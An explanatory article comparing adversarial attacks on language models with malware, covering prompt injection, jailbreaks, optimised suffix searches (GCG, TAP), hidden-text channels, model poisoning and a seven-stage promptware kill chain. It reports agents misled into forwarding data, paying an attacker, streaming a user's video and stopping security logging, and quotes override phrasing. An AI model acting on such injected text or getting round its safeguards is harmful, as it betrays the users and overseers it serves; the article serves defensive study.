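# Adversarial attacks on language models, how they differ from malware, and how the two combine in two-stage attacks

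## Malware, language models and agents

An adversarial attack on a language model is an attempt to make a non-malicious model do something its owner and user do not want. The attacker uses crafted text, images or sound recordings as input, without altering the model itself. Malware, by contrast, is software written to do unauthorised harm on the machine that runs it. The two rarely overlapped while language models only produced text for people to read, and a successful attack on a chatbot usually led to an embarrassing or harmful answer. Many models can now run commands, install software and send email, so an attacker who misleads one can use it to get malware onto a computer.

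### Malware, exploits and payloads

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security definitions taken from many government documents. One common wording defines malware as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see the data, integrity means that nobody has altered data or programs without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Other wordings in the same entry are narrower. Several require that someone insert the program covertly, and one counts only code that has successfully infected a machine. NIST warns readers not to treat any entry in the glossary as "official" or "preferred". All the wordings include a harmful purpose, and nearly all refer to code,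 a program or software, which is why security researchers disagree about whether a paragraph of plain English could qualify as malware.

The parts of an ordinary attack have separate names. Suppose an employee opens an emailed invoice and a password stealer ends up on the laptop. The word processor had a bug in the routine that displays pictures. This bug is the vulnerability, which NIST's *vulnerability* entry describes as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The invoice contains a picture malformed to trigger the bug, which makes the word processor, a legitimate program, run instructions hidden in the file. The malformed picture is the exploit. The hidden instructions then fetch a small program that records keystrokes and sends the passwords to the attacker. This program is the payload, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre says is normally the part of a malware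 program that performs the malicious action. Microsoft's *Describe malware* classes such programs as spyware, a type of payload that it lists beside ransomware and backdoors.

Official sources define "exploit" somewhat differently. CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it in *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines it more broadly in *Explore Terms* as a technique for breaching security. The broader definition suits language models better, because attackers often send a model something other than software. Here, an exploit is an input or technique that makes a legitimate program do what it should not.

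The same theft can happen without any bug. Documents may contain macros, small programs that a word processor can run. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes the macro virus, malicious code that attaches itself to documents and uses macros to run. If the employee clicks the button that permits macros, the word processor works as designed but runs the attacker's instructions. CERT/CC notes that some malware involves exploits and some does not. The macro version of the invoice is the more useful comparison for language models, where there is often no discrete bug to find and repair.

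### What goes into a language model

A language model calculates which token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The software running the model adds a token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment. Developers usually first train a model to predict the next token across a very large amount of internet text. They then train it on example answers and on human comparisons of its outputs, so that it tends to answer questions usefully and refuse dangerous requests (NIST, 2025).

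People usually use a language model through an application, which assembles the model's context. NIST illustrates this with a financial assistant. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, tell the model to be helpful and concise. The context also holds the user's earlier question about a company's net income, the answer to it, and a new question about the company's cash flow. Finally, the application searches a database and adds third-party documents that look relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the third-party documents as one sequence of tokens.

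Applications usually label these parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the rest, but the labels are just more input to the same calculation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only ever the "next token". He gives the example of a recruiter whose application asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to assess.

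### Agents and tool calls

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that "agent" has no settled definition. It uses the word for any system that pursues a goal for a user and calls on external tools to do so. NIST's definition is wider and covers any program that takes self-directed actions towards a goal someone else has set. Here, an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, and the harness is the software that connects them. Some agents browse the web, some work through an inbox, and coding agents operate inside a programmer's working environment. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on adopting agents, which CISA described as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments.

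A model only produces output, so something else has to carry out any action. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." One example is a coding agent whose user has asked it to repair a failing test.

1. The application sends the model the user's request with a description of each available tool, for example one that runs commands and one that edits files.
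2. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the command that runs the test.
3. The application reads the tool call and carries it out.
4. The application adds the result, here the error message from the test, to the context and sends the whole context back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no further tool call in it.

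OpenAI documents much the same exchange, in which the developer's code carries out the actions the model suggests. Steps 3 and 4 of the loop matter for security. At step 3, text turns into action, often before anyone has looked at it. At step 4, outside material enters the context, including web pages, error messages and other people's files that the user has never seen. In a long task, this may happen hundreds of times.

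The permissions that apply at step 3 depend on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic, most tool calls go to tools that developers define and run in their own applications. These calls have the same permissions as the application. A coding agent that a programmer starts on a laptop normally runs under the programmer's account, so its commands can reach the same files, saved credentials and network connections as commands the programmer types, unless someone has deliberately narrowed its access. The operating system allows or refuses a command based on the account that runs it, regardless of who came up with the command. Anthropic runs some other tools, including web search and one kind of code execution, on its own servers, so a harmful command there would run on the company's machines instead of the user's.

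The harm an attack does can depend on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attack with little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions) could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them.

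### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An adversarial input is text, an image or audio that an attacker crafts to make a model behave in ways its owner and user do not want. Most of the adversarial inputs that matter for agents are prompt injections, in which the attacker places instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in September 2022.

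In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application. For example, a customer might type instructions into a shop's chatbot that override the shop's own and make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the attacker doesn't need to use the application at all. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that direct the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The harm falls on a user who has done nothing wrong. Indirect injection also scales with little effort, as Brodt and colleagues observe, because a single poisoned page can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

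A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse or its operators told it to refuse. In the classic case, a user seeking forbidden information coaxes the model into playing a character with no rules. Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and even official documents have changed how they distinguish the two. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks under "direct prompting attack", a broader category that covers attacks by the system's main user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for instructions from a third party, which excludes direct injection.

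Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking most usefully, by treating them as different steps in an attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's context, and jailbreaking overcomes a refusal that would otherwise stop the model from acting on them. An attack may need both. But if the instructions ask for something the model would ordinarily do, injection alone may be enough. For an agent, this includes a great deal, such as forwarding an email or installing a software package. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives limited protection against an attacker whose request looks routine.

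### Tampered models and malware that uses a model

In all these attacks, the model is the one its developer meant to release. Once the hostile text is out of the context, the model behaves normally again, unless the agent has saved the text in long-term memory. Two other problems sound similar but need different remedies.

Some attackers tamper with the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data. NIST describes how an attacker could do this when a dataset is a list of web addresses, by buying some of the listed domains and replacing their content. The aim may be to create a backdoor, where a particular word or phrase triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. In model poisoning, the attacker offers other developers a ready-made model that already contains the backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training, including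 safety training. Specialists sometimes call these models trojans, which is confusing because a Trojan horse is also a type of ordinary malware. A model file can also be malware in the ordinary sense, because some model file formats can hold program code that runs when a user loads the file. A scanner may catch that code, but a backdoor in the model's numerical parameters contains no hostile program to detect.

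The other problem is malware that uses a model as a component. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms typically carry fixed code for particular vulnerabilities. This one ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the computers it had hijacked, and used the model to work out a separate way into each new machine. On an isolated test network it reached half the machines in about five days. Nobody misled the model, because the worm's builders chose it, hosted it and gave it its goal. Safety controls at a commercial AI company would have made no difference, since the worm had no connection to one. The Frontier Model Forum likewise separates the security of agents in benign use from the threat of criminals who run their own agents.

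### Two-stage attacks

From here on, a two-stage attack means one that first misleads a benign model, then uses the model's resulting action to start a second stage, which usually runs conventional hostile code. The hand-over is the point at which the model's output becomes that action. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page of technical advice. A coding agent reads the page and issues a tool call to install a package that contains a password stealer. The hidden instructions serve the same purpose as the malformed picture in the emailed invoice, and the payload could be the same program.

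Security writers also count stages in other ways. *Exploit Payload*, a glossary entry from the security-training company PentesterLab, describes a "staged" payload as one in which a small loader arrives first and then fetches the main program. Both pieces are conventional code and would fall within the second stage of a two-stage attack. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, starting with prompt injection and then jailbreaking. Later stages cover persistence, spreading to other systems and the attacker's final objective. They say attackers may skip or merge stages. The coding agent's installation of the package could therefore be part of a two-stage attack, deliver a staged payload and cover only three or four of Brodt and colleagues' seven stages.

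## How a crafted input makes an ordinary model act for an attacker

The first stage of a two-stage attack relies on a weakness in language models, which may act on an attacker's text the first time they read it. Engineers learned to remove this weakness from databases, so a well-built database can store the same text without acting on it.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

Suppose a recruitment website has a search box for surnames, and its software pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language many databases use. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The application sends the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, then supplies the surname separately as a value.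 Because the database has already fixed the structure of the command, it searches for the typed SQL as if it were a surname and finds no match. As David C explains, with this method the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

A database could also safely store the CV from David C's example, including its hidden instruction for a model to approve the applicant. But a prompt has no equivalent of the gap in the SQL command, so the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's both affect the model's output. If the hidden instruction makes approval more likely than an honest score, the recruiter will probably see an approval. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 48 instructions promoting job candidates in a survey that covered 1.2 billion web addresses.

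The markers that developers put between the parts of a prompt don't provide this separation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes them as special tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

A model can misjudge who is speaking even when the markers are correct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces this to training data in which text marked as the user's always looks like something a user would write, and likewise for other roles, so a model can learn to recognise a role by style. To test this, the researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and used them to build probes, which detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. When injected text imitated a role, the model internally treated it as that role. Other cues that an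 attacker controls, such as the text's position or a statement that the user wrote it, also influenced the role the model assigned.

Markers and structure make attacks less likely to work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on web pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. A parameterised query rules out SQL injection completely, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever find a defence that does the same for prompt injection.

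### Writing text that persuades

An attacker can make an adversarial input by writing something convincing. According to Brodt and colleagues, early attackers mostly told the model outright to disregard previous instructions. Later ones gave it a persona or a fictional setting that supposedly had no rules, or spread a request over many conversational turns. Writing these inputs by hand takes a good deal of trial and error, but another language model can write them instead.

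Hofer and colleagues adapted an automated method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses three models. An attacker model writes several candidate injections, and the target agent encounters each one while carrying out an ordinary task. An evaluator model scores the agent's response from 1 to 10, based on how ready the agent seemed to pursue the attacker's goal. The attacker model uses the scores and the agent's replies to rewrite the most promising candidates. The search only requires sending text to the target and observing what it does, without access to its internal workings.

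The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. The researchers made 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action in the simulation, for example by sending an unauthorised email. TAP succeeded in about 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and in fewer than 5% against GPT-5, a leading model at the time. However, when the researchers optimised one reusable wrapper for many different goals and ran the whole search four times, at least one attempt worked on 30% of the pairs.

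The two models were vulnerable to different kinds of injection. Qwen3-4B often followed the first generic message that claimed special authority, such as a fake system alert. GPT-5 tended to ignore these and continue with the user's task. The injections that worked on it looked like ordinary parts of the document. In one test, the user had asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the injection was written as payment details in that bill. GPT-5's response flagged the account number as odd and included a request for confirmation, but its plan still used the attacker's details. Another successful injection was a claim that the agent had to delete a certain file before the calendar would accept the event the user wanted to create.

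More capable models also write more effective attacks. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, the reusable wrappers succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 10.7% of attempts, and with GPT-5 they succeeded in 45.2%. Because of safety training, some attacker models refused to write injections, and some wrote injections that warned the target not to trust the injected text. The researchers reduced refusals by describing the work as a defensive security test.

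### Searching for tokens that produce a chosen output

The other method need not produce readable text at all. The attacker picks an output and has a program search for a string of tokens that makes this output more likely. The search tries to solve the following problem:

minimise over s: Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

- x is the part of the context that stays fixed during the search, such as the system prompt and the user's request.
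- s is the attacker's string, the only thing the search may change.
- y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen output, and yₜ is the token at position t.
- p is the probability that the model assigns to yₜ, given x, s and the tokens of the chosen output that come before yₜ.
- Σₜ means that the program adds up the results for every position t.

The total is called the loss. Each term is zero if the model is certain to produce the right token at that position, and it grows as the token becomes less likely. For example, if the three tokens of a chosen output have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the chance of getting all three is their product, 9%, and the loss (using natural logarithms) is about 2.41. If a change to one token in s raises the middle probability to 0.8, the chance of the whole output rises to 36% and the loss falls to about 1.02.

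*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this objective to create jailbreaks. The researchers added a 20-token suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse, and the search then adjusted the suffix. Their chosen output was only the opening of an answer, a short phrase that agreed to the request and repeated it. A model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to answer. A complete harmful answer would have been a poor target because a request has many possible answers and the suffix would have fitted only one. If the target had been a single word of agreement, the search might have found a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless.

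Text is hard to search because tokens are discrete, so a program has to replace whole tokens and can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single replacements, too many to test at every step. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), narrows the choice using the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. GCG uses them to list promising replacements for each position in the suffix, tests a random sample of these on the model, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The 2023 experiments repeated this process for 500 steps. The testing is necessary because replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient's estimate is reliable only for small ones.

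This procedure requires the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, which companies don't publish for their most capable commercial models. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can do without the target's weights, because GCG needs gradients only to make the shortlist. The researchers made the shortlist with a different model that they ran themselves, then sent the best candidates to the target to measure their loss and choose among them. Against a version of GPT-3.5, the attack produced the exact harmful string they wanted in 79.6% of cases, for at most 10 cents per string. Exact strings matter for agents, because a tool call has to name the right tool and supply the right arguments. The method depended on the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, and OpenAI restricted that information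 in 2023 and again in 2024, which made the attack more expensive.

Hofer and colleagues later tested how much the gradients contribute. They used GCG to place optimised tokens before and after a plainly worded goal, then ran the same search with random replacements instead of the gradient's suggestions. On two of the AgentDojo environments, the random version did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time against 25% for the gradient version. Across the full set of tests, persuasive text from TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B about twice as often as GCG and took less computing time. On this evidence, an attacker who wants to misdirect an agent will usually do better with persuasive text than with optimised tokens.

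The search methods are still improving, and AI agents now help design them. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 earlier methods and had them invent, test and revise new ones without human help. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, but the new methods beat every earlier one, including against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

### Why an attack on one model may work on another

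An attacker without access to the target can build an adversarial input on a different model, and it may still work on the target. To make this more likely, Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix over 25 harmful requests and several open models at once, adding up the losses. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 further requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled them.

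In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked inside models to explain why some suffixes work on requests other than the ones they were made for. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models and calculated each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed the model's activity strongly away from this direction were the most likely to work on other requests. Whether two requests had similar meanings made little difference. Such a suffix makes refusal less likely in general, so it can work on requests that its maker never tried.

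Some earlier research on image classifiers, which Ball and colleagues cite, found that separately trained models tend to learn similar fragile features. This would help explain why an input that misleads one model can also mislead another. The effect can be stronger in one direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of two models, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama.

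Newer results show that transfer works best between closely related models. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The injections succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that a suffix made on one defended Llama model succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on a second with a related defence, while suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on that second model. These experiments may understate what a determined attacker could do, because Hofer and colleagues optimised on a single small model. They note that optimising on several models, as Zou and colleagues had done, might improve the results.

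An attacker can also search too long. In the 2023 experiments, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, because the suffix was becoming too specialised. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes the same effect between requests. In a small test of 15 suffixes, those with a high loss, which had apparently failed at their original task, succeeded on other requests in 71.3% of attempts. The most widely effective suffix was in this high-loss group. *SALSA* (2026) addresses the problem with a method that learns what effective suffixes have in common and generates new ones that work across many requests.

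### How the text reaches the model

An indirect injection needs a channel from the attacker to the model, and any material an agent collects while working can serve as one.

Web pages are the easiest channel to study. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in places that a browser never displays, including comments in the page's code and the headers that a server sends before the page. Many of the others were in the page itself but hard to see, because the text matched the background colour, was shrunk to almost nothing or was placed behind another element. These injections can reach an AI system without a person noticing them, because the system often receives the page's underlying code or the text extracted from it.

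Site operators had placed 78% of these injections on their own sites, often to confuse automated scrapers or forbid the reuse of their content. Google searched the same public archive of web pages and found many pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions to keep AI agents away, as well as a smaller group of injections that aimed to steal data or destroy files. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

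Emails and documents can hide text in much the same way. François Deruty of the security company Sekoia, interviewed for Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, compares the trick to old jokes in white type on a white background, and says an attacker could fit an instruction between the sign-off and the signature. Brodt and colleagues describe hiding text in Unicode characters that many applications don't display but a model still receives. In PDF files, the text that software extracts may differ from what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used this difference to add a problem to an algebra quiz without changing its printed appearance. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that such an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user.

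Coding agents read text from software repositories, including documentation, code comments and other people's bug reports. They also read descriptions of their tools, and a hostile instruction in a description can influence an agent before it uses the tool. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that provide tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Others come with "skills", packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a particular job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner that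 looks only for hostile code would therefore find little in many of these components. The percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common the problem is overall.

The simpler of two ways to attack a model through images or sound is to put words in a picture or a recording. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes systems that use separate components to read text in images or transcribe speech, then add the result to the model's context. Designers often treat this text as neutral, but unless the system records where it came from, the model can't reliably distinguish a stranger's words in a photograph from the user's own.

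The second route is to optimise the image or sound itself. An attacker can make small changes to many pixels at once and use gradients to steer them towards a chosen output, which avoids the difficulty of replacing one token at a time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much easier this makes the search. The researchers altered the numbers that represent tokens inside an open model, Llama 2, instead of the tokens themselves. On average, they needed fewer than nine steps to make the model start an answer it should have refused. An outsider sending a picture to someone else's agent wouldn't have the full control of the model that this experiment required, but could still vary the picture almost continuously.

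### When injection needs a jailbreak

Many attackers add a jailbreak to an injection in case the model refuses. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their survey tried to replace the model's current task, and 43% added jailbreak-style language to loosen its restrictions. An optimised string, like the jailbreak suffixes that Zou and colleagues produced, can serve the same purpose. An attacker could in principle place a similar string in a web page or document beside the injected instruction.

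Many useful requests don't need this help. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to write an answer sheet for the algebra quiz. The hidden text contained a sixth algebra problem that looked just like the other five, along with several odd requests, including one for the assistant to identify itself and another involving a cryptographic signature. Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth problem. Codex said it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Each assistant had only one run per version of the quiz, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. But it shows that a model can recognise suspicious text and still let a stranger add to its work if the addition resembles the user's task.

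The same thing can cause harm when the task is more sensitive. Adrien Merveille, the French technical director of the security company Check Point, told Clubic about a firm that used AI agents to examine its security logs. Attackers knew that a free-text field in their web requests would end up in the logs, so they used it to tell the agent to stop recording activity from a certain address for ten minutes, and the agent did. Clubic gives only Merveille's account and doesn't name the firm, but the story fits the mechanism. Changing what it records is an ordinary action for such an agent, and the request doesn't resemble the dangerous topics that models learn to refuse. The request was harmful because of who made it, a problem that security engineers know from other confused deputies.

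Installing a package is just as ordinary for a coding agent. Adding jailbreak language to a request to install one could even make the attack less likely to succeed, because a filter can look for claims of special authority and orders to abandon earlier instructions. Hofer and colleagues point out that injections written to look like normal document content contain much less for such a filter to detect.

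An injection with routine wording can still fail. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, GPT-5 often asked the user for more details after reading an injection, even when the injected text included an instruction not to ask questions. The attack then usually failed because it relied on the agent acting without waiting for an answer.

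## What separates an adversarial input from malware

A hidden instruction to install a package can do as much harm as a malicious program attached to an email. Whether security teams classify the instruction itself as malware affects what they scan for, what they can repair and whom they hold responsible. The table compares typical malware, such as the password stealer from the emailed invoice, with a typical adversarial input, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.

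| | Malware | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| What executes it | The processor, or an interpreter in the case of scripts and macros | A model turns it into output, and the harness carries out any tool call |
| Effect | Usually the same each time under the same conditions | Varies with the model, the surrounding text and chance |
| Harm without a susceptible model | Yes | No |
| Permissions it uses | Those of the account that runs it, unless an exploit gains more | Those of the agent and its tools |
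| What a scanner can match | Known files, fragments of code, typical behaviour | Known phrases and signs of hidden text, which attackers can change |
| How it persists | Files on disk, scheduled tasks, start-up settings | Documents the agent will read again, saved memories, instruction files |
| What counts as a repair | Removing the program and fixing any bug that let it in | Removing the text and limiting what the agent can do; no known fix stops models from acting on such text |

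### Interpreters, permissions and refusals

An adversarial input does nothing until a susceptible model reads it, but this need for a legitimate interpreter doesn't distinguish it from malware. A hostile macro needs a word processor to run it, and a hostile script in a web page needs a browser, yet security specialists call both malicious code.

Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with three older kinds of attack and find it most similar to script injection, in which an attacker gets the interpreter of a language such as JavaScript or Python to run hostile code. Both attacks take place inside an application, can affect much more than that application, and can end with the attacker running code on the machine.

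A hostile macro and a misled coding agent on the same laptop would normally both run under the employee's account, so permissions don't separate malware from adversarial inputs either.

The effect of the input is a better test. Brodt and colleagues list the outcomes of the three older attacks as deterministic and those of prompt injection as non-deterministic. A JavaScript interpreter follows a published specification, so a given statement means the same thing every time. The interpreter may reject a statement that contains a syntax error or lacks permission, but it cannot assess whether the statement serves the user. A sentence has no such fixed meaning for a model, whose response depends on the rest of the context, its training and usually some randomness in the choice of tokens. An injection that often works on one model may therefore almost never work on another. A model can also recognise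 a request as suspicious and refuse it.

Adversarial inputs and ordinary exploits can both fail, so chance alone doesn't distinguish them well. Many attacks on memory bugs depend on guessing where the operating system has placed a program's data, and a wrong guess crashes the program. An attacker who finds out the address can make such an exploit reliable. But an attacker can't look up what a paragraph will make a model do and has to try it, and a result from one model may not hold for the next version.

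### The input as an exploit

On one view, an adversarial input is closer to an exploit than to malware. It gets a legitimate program to do something it should not, and something else then does the damage. If the attacker's package were empty, a coding agent that obeyed the hidden instruction to install it would only install a harmless package. David C describes prompt injection as a class of application vulnerability, which fits this view because an exploit takes advantage of a vulnerability.

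Some of the best evidence for this distinction comes from Brodt and colleagues, who favour a different label. They describe demonstrations in which a web page misled an agent, either Anthropic's computer-use agent or the coding agent Devin, into running an attacker's code. The code installed a conventional remote-control program, which maintained the attacker's access and received further commands. In their analysis, the language model gave the attacker a way in but played no part afterwards.

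The exploit view works less well when there is no second program. If hidden text in an email gets an agent to forward confidential messages to a stranger, the theft is complete once the agent has sent them. One could still treat the wording that gets the model to comply as the exploit and the request to forward the messages as the payload. But sometimes the two can't be separated, as in the bill that misled GPT-5, where the same few words made the request look legitimate and told the agent where to send the money.

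The word "exploit" may also suggest a discrete bug that a programmer could correct, which an injection, like a hostile macro, doesn't need.

### The model as a confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote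 the billing records.

Hardy finds no fault in the code that wrote the output, which was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory could have blocked legitimate ones.

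Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the debugging output to it.

Hardy also mentions Trojan horses as a companion problem. Someone who runs a Trojan horse lends their authority to a hostile program. At Tymshare, the compiler was a legitimate program, and the customer had supplied only a file name. Few people would call a file name malware, even one that destroyed a company's billing records. A misled agent is in the compiler's position and the attacker's text is in the file name's, which is a good reason to keep adversarial inputs and malware in separate categories.

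David C applies the idea to language models, but he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy and, in his view, can't fix this one. Hardy's solution relies on the compiler's programmers deciding in advance which capability goes with which output. But in an agent, the model chooses a tool and its arguments each time, based on a context that may include text the attacker added. Capabilities could still limit the files an agent can reach, but they couldn't ensure that the agent uses its access only for the right person.

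The confused-deputy account explains the attack well, but it also fits many other attacks. The research organisation MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses describes a confused deputy (*CWE-441*) as a product that passes on a request without preserving its origin, so that the request seems to be the product's own. This matches an agent whose commands reach the operating system under the programmer's name. But the entry also notes that one could see a confused deputy in most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including SQL injection and buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory. In each case the vulnerable program already has the authority that the attacker wants. The malformed picture in the invoice would also fit this description.

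The main difference from older attacks is therefore the one David C describes with the word "inherently". He is describing the model, and he does not say what to call the text, which could be a one-line trick or something that persists for months.

### Promptware

Brodt and colleagues argue that some of these texts have become a class of malware, which they call promptware. They define it as a "polymorphic family of prompts engineered to behave like malware" that exploits a language model and abuses the context, permissions and functions of the surrounding application. "Polymorphic" means that the prompts can vary in form while serving the same purpose. They may be text, images or audio.

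The definition of promptware excludes conventional software exploits, even in applications that use a language model. An attacker who takes control of a chatbot's server through a buffer overflow has not used promptware, because no prompt started the attack and the model played no part in it. This holds even if the attacker steals the same data that a promptware attack would have.

The case for the name rests on a sequence of seven stages, which the researchers adapted from the "kill chains" that security analysts use to describe long intrusions:

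1. **Initial access.** The attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. There are no user accounts to take over at this point, so "privilege" means the model's willingness to use abilities it already has.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The instructions direct the model to work out which files, tools and services it can reach. Attackers traditionally do this before they break in, but here it comes afterwards and the victim's own model does the work.
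4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive beyond one session. They may sit in an email or document that the application will retrieve again when it seems relevant, or in a long-term memory that the application adds to every conversation.
5. **Command and control.** The application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal later. This requires persistence.
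6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets the final result, such as stolen data, a payment or the ability to run code.

Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Google's assistant in which the injected instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user without their knowledge. Spyware does much the same, but here the assistant, the calendar and Zoom were all legitimate programs. In another demonstration, a prompt in an email instructed an email assistant to copy the prompt into new messages along with private data. The recipients' assistants could then do the same, so the prompt could spread like a worm.

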